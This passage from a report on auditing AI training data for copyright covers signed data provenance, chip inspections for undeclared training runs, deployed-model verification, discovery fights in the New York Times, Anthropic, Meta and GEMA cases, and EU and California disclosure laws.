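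The sources would have to sign what they supply, or the developer could invent the first entry. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give a theoretical reason for this in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* They prove, in a standard idealised setting, that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every computation that depends on outside sources, such as the web. If each source signs its answers, efficient proofs become possible for all such computations. By analogy, if suppliers signed their data, a developer could prove that every item came from a licensed supplier without revealing the items.

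Signatures still leave a way to launder data. The developer could paraphrase the books on an unrecorded computer, post the result on a website and "collect" it from there, or buy paraphrases made the same way from a contractor. The signature would correctly identify the website or contractor. A publisher could then ask where that supplier got the text. This is more specific than asking whether the model was trained on a book, but it only helps if someone is obliged to answer.

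Text written by a private teacher model raises the same problem. Jia and colleagues require a record for any earlier model whose weights the developer starts from. To cover distillation, the rule would also have to apply to any model that wrote or rewrote the training data.

### Undeclared runs and the deployed model

A developer could also keep the books out of the record by training on them in a separate run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains first on privately scraped data and then on an approved dataset. A record of only the second stage would be accurate but incomplete. The checks on the starting weights address this, and Choi and colleagues' version is stricter because the declared data determines what those weights must be.

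An auditor who has the released weights can easily detect training done after the record ends, because the weights won't match the last entry. Liu and Sharma tried to change a finished model's behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the check detected every altered model they reported.

A secret run that produces a separate model, such as a teacher for distillation, leaves no trace in the declared model's record. An auditor has to account for the developer's computers to find it. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors examine a random sample of chips. If 1% of a developer's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, inspecting 230 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. Shavit calculated that, for a developer with 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end would take roughly 770 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about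 30 times smaller, would take around 24,000 a year.

The scheme works only for chips that inspectors know about. Shavit proposed tracking new chips from the few factories that make them, but companies had already bought hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features. Some chips would also need exemptions, because the same hardware is used for climate models and other scientific work.

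Copyright disputes can involve much smaller training runs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model for one pass over the 34 O'Reilly books would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the speed Shavit assumes for an Nvidia H100, one chip would take 24 minutes, compared with about ten years for GPT-3. Paraphrasing the books involves no training, so a search for undeclared training runs would miss it.

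The auditor also has to know that customers are using the recorded model. If the weights are published, anyone can hash them and compare the hash with the record. A closed service would have to prove that its answers came from the recorded model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that can now do this for a whole generated answer at once. Attested servers could provide similar evidence with less computation, but they are open to the same physical attacks. Either kind of evidence has to cover answers to ordinary customers as well as to the auditor, or the developer could run the recorded model for the auditor and a different one for customers.

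## Court cases and disclosure rules

An American court can order a developer to open records that an outside auditor would not see. During discovery, the stage before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and provide witnesses who answer questions under oath. The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI shows in unusual detail what happens when discovery covers training data.

### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

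The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers and a group of book authors have related cases before the same two judges. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles most discovery disputes, and District Judge Sidney Stein can overrule Wang's orders.

In February 2024 the Times asked for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect its pretraining data instead. At a hearing that September, its lawyers said it had no tools for searching the data efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. Wang ordered a supervised inspection in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers' lawyers and experts could now search the data itself for articles, but on laptops that OpenAI provided and controlled.

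The publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), describe nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines, though they had no reason to think it was deliberate. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that the Times had requested a change of settings, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. Neither side says any training data disappeared. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf.

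### Deleted books and chat logs

The authors suing OpenAI wanted two datasets called Books1 and Books2. According to their brief in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI deleted both in the summer of 2022, along with everything else it had downloaded from the pirate site LibGen, and told the authors in March 2024. In Wang's summary, quoted by LegalReader, OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because it wasn't using them, then claimed that its reasons were confidential legal advice, and changed its position several times.

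In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Wang thought the messages could help show wilful infringement, which allows higher damages. A district judge set the order aside in February 2026, according to Law360, so the messages stayed secret.

A company has to preserve evidence only once it is being sued or should expect to be. OpenAI deleted the books about a year before anyone sued it for copyright infringement. The authors suing OpenAI say it consulted outside litigation lawyers before the deletion, which might suggest that it expected a lawsuit, but they can't read the messages that could settle the question.

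The dispute over chat logs mostly concerns what ChatGPT told its users. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that the order disregarded its users' privacy, according to a later order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the full 20 million. It told Wang in a letter that it had offered to pick out the relevant conversations by matching text (OpenAI, 2025). Wang ordered it to produce them all, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

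### The motion for sanctions

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say that an internal project called Giraffe had already produced tools for searching the training datasets for their articles, as well as 78 million chats with personal details removed, and that OpenAI concealed this for two years. If they are right, OpenAI could audit its own data while the publishers were struggling to do so in San Francisco. This form of evasion doesn't change the data or the model, so no test of the model would detect it.

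The table separates what News Plaintiffs allege from what the court has decided.

| Subject | Allegation | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools | OpenAI falsely said it could not search its training data or logs | None |
| Deleted logs | OpenAI deleted billions of chats, some of them after the preservation order | None; in February 2026 Wang called compliance an ongoing issue |
| The 20 million chats | OpenAI replaced about 10% of the sample and redacted it too heavily | Wang called the first version, with 19 billion redactions, unusable |
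| OpenAI's witness | The witness was unprepared, and OpenAI obstructed the questioning | Wang agreed and ordered more questioning |

The last decision is the most formal finding against OpenAI. According to MLex's *OpenAI witness wasn't prepared, will sit for extra deposition, US judge rules* (2026), Wang put off deciding on sanctions but found that the witness's answers and the pattern of objections had frustrated the examination. The publishers rely mainly on the second round of questioning for their claims about Giraffe. The public version blacks out most of the key testimony, so outsiders can't check whether it supports those claims.

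OpenAI denies the allegations, which a spokesperson called "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its formal answer in August, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Its earlier filings suggest a narrower defence. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that the Giraffe tool the publishers had identified did not do what they were asking for, and later that the project's analysis addressed a different but closely related question.

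No ruling on the motion had been reported by early November 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were also still waiting for a decision on their requests for judgment without a trial.

The publishers' side has had problems with evidence too. OpenAI says the Times deleted records of its own use of OpenAI's models. It also says plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October 2026, after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had not disclosed paying for it.

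### What documents showed about Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors in California, Judge William Alsup's order of June 2025 relied on the company's files and its employees' testimony, and used no membership test. One of Anthropic's founders downloaded the roughly 197,000 pirated books in Books3 in early 2021. Anthropic later downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen and two million from another pirate library. It also bought millions of printed books, which left purchase records, then scanned them and threw the paper away.

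The order described how Anthropic copied books from this central library, cleaned the copies and turned them into tokens for training. Anthropic did not deny copying the books but argued that training on them was fair use, an American exception to copyright. The authors who sued did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users. An auditor who could only query Claude might have found no evidence of the copying, but the authors' case did not depend on Claude's answers.

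Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The issues left for trial therefore mainly concerned downloading and storing books, whether or not Anthropic had trained on a particular title. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) also traces Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement to download claims. The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, far fewer than the seven million pirated copies, partly because it excluded duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration.

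The case shows how much an inclusion claim can benefit when a developer has kept its files. Anthropic still had its copies and lists of what it had downloaded, so the authors suing it could look up individual titles. Those suing OpenAI can't do that with Books1 and Books2.

### What courts have made of model outputs

A German court relied more heavily on a model's answers. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics in the training data with the text ChatGPT produced in response to simple requests. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, which is essentially the argument Zhang and colleagues make for verbatim passages. The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this counted as copying under German law.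 The answers mattered more as evidence that the models contained the lyrics than as evidence that OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI could still appeal.

Meta downloaded the books at issue in *Kadrey v. Meta* from pirate libraries and trained its Llama models on them. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, experts could not get the models to produce more than about 50 words of any of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025 but stressed that the authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments.

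The Times' complaint included an exhibit of articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI says the Times used manipulated prompts to get them. In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts and for permission to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Anyone who plans to use a model's answers in court should keep every prompt, including unsuccessful ones.

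The parties also disagree about how often ordinary users receive copied articles. PPC Land reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures can be true, because a developer can train on millions of articles that its model rarely reproduces.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, partly because OpenAI replaced about a tenth of it. The replacements alone probably don't explain the low count. The original chats would have doubled the count only if they had contained about 11 times as many reproductions per chat as the rest of the sample. Output filters may matter more. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reciting protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins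 Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

ChatGPT can fetch web pages while it answers, so an article copied in a chat log may come from one of those pages rather than from the training data. An auditor testing what the model learned has to exclude such answers.

### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

Lawsuits start after the harm has occurred, and only if somebody can afford to sue. Disclosure laws require developers to describe their training data even if nobody has accused them of wrongdoing.

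The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the official template, providers have to list the main public datasets, state whether they licensed data from rightsholders, and name the AI models they used to generate synthetic data. For scraped websites, they have to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though the requirement is lower for small companies. They don't have to list individual works. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

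California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must state where the data came from, whether any of it is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether they cleaned or modified it. It must also address the use of synthetic data.

| | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
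| Who checks the summary | The European Commission's AI Office | The law names nobody |
| Records they can demand | Technical documentation, including where the data came from and how the provider filtered it; access to the model and its source code | None under this law |
| Penalty for a false answer | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in this law; general consumer-protection law might apply |

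The AI Office has been able to use these enforcement powers only since August 2026. It can fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, even if the mistake is negligent. But according to the Act's preamble, the office should check whether providers have met the duty without assessing the training data work by work. A publisher can't expect the office to check whether a particular book was used, and has no right under the Act to see the confidential records.

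State lawyers in California could try to treat a false summary as an unfair business practice, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Someone would first have to discover that the summary was false, and AB 2013 provides no way to do that.

Neither summary would reliably reveal data laundering. A developer that had a language model paraphrase the 34 O'Reilly books could truthfully report that it used synthetic data. The disclosures may be more useful in a later lawsuit, where a plaintiff could compare a specific public statement with the company's files.

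### What a court can compel and what it cannot

Courts can compel a developer to hand over evidence about its decisions, which no test of a model can provide. For example, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of its president's journal. Emails can show why a developer chose a dataset, and invoices can show whether it paid. A witness can explain an obscure file name, though it may take a long time to get a witness who is prepared, as the Giraffe dispute shows.

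Courts can also punish the destruction of evidence. Under the federal rules, if a party loses electronic records it should have kept, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the court can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable (an adverse inference). The publishers need only show that such intent is more likely than not. A court can sanction a party for violating a direct order without proof of intent.

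An adverse inference may be a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a developer holds records that would certainly make it lose a $100 million case. If it destroys them, there is a 50% chance that the court finds out, presumes the records were damaging and rules against it. Otherwise, the accuser loses for lack of evidence. Destroying the records therefore halves the developer's expected loss, to $50 million. To remove the financial incentive, the court would have to impose an extra penalty of at least $100 million whenever it caught the developer. Making the developer pay the accuser's legal fees is unlikely to add that much.

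Even a developer that obeys the court can withhold confidential legal advice, and it can't produce records it never made. The technical training records described earlier would help only if the developer began keeping them before the dispute. A claim can also fail if the model was trained abroad. Getty Images dropped its main training claim against Stability AI in Britain because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place there, even though Stability's image generator sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks.

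Litigated cases are a small and unrepresentative sample of disputes over training data. The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, which few authors or small publishers could afford. People also tend to sue when they already have evidence, such as recited articles or a known pirate library, so a developer that successfully hid its use of their work would probably never appear in court. Other cases settle before a judge decides the disputed facts. These cases can't show how often developers conceal their training data, or how often they succeed.
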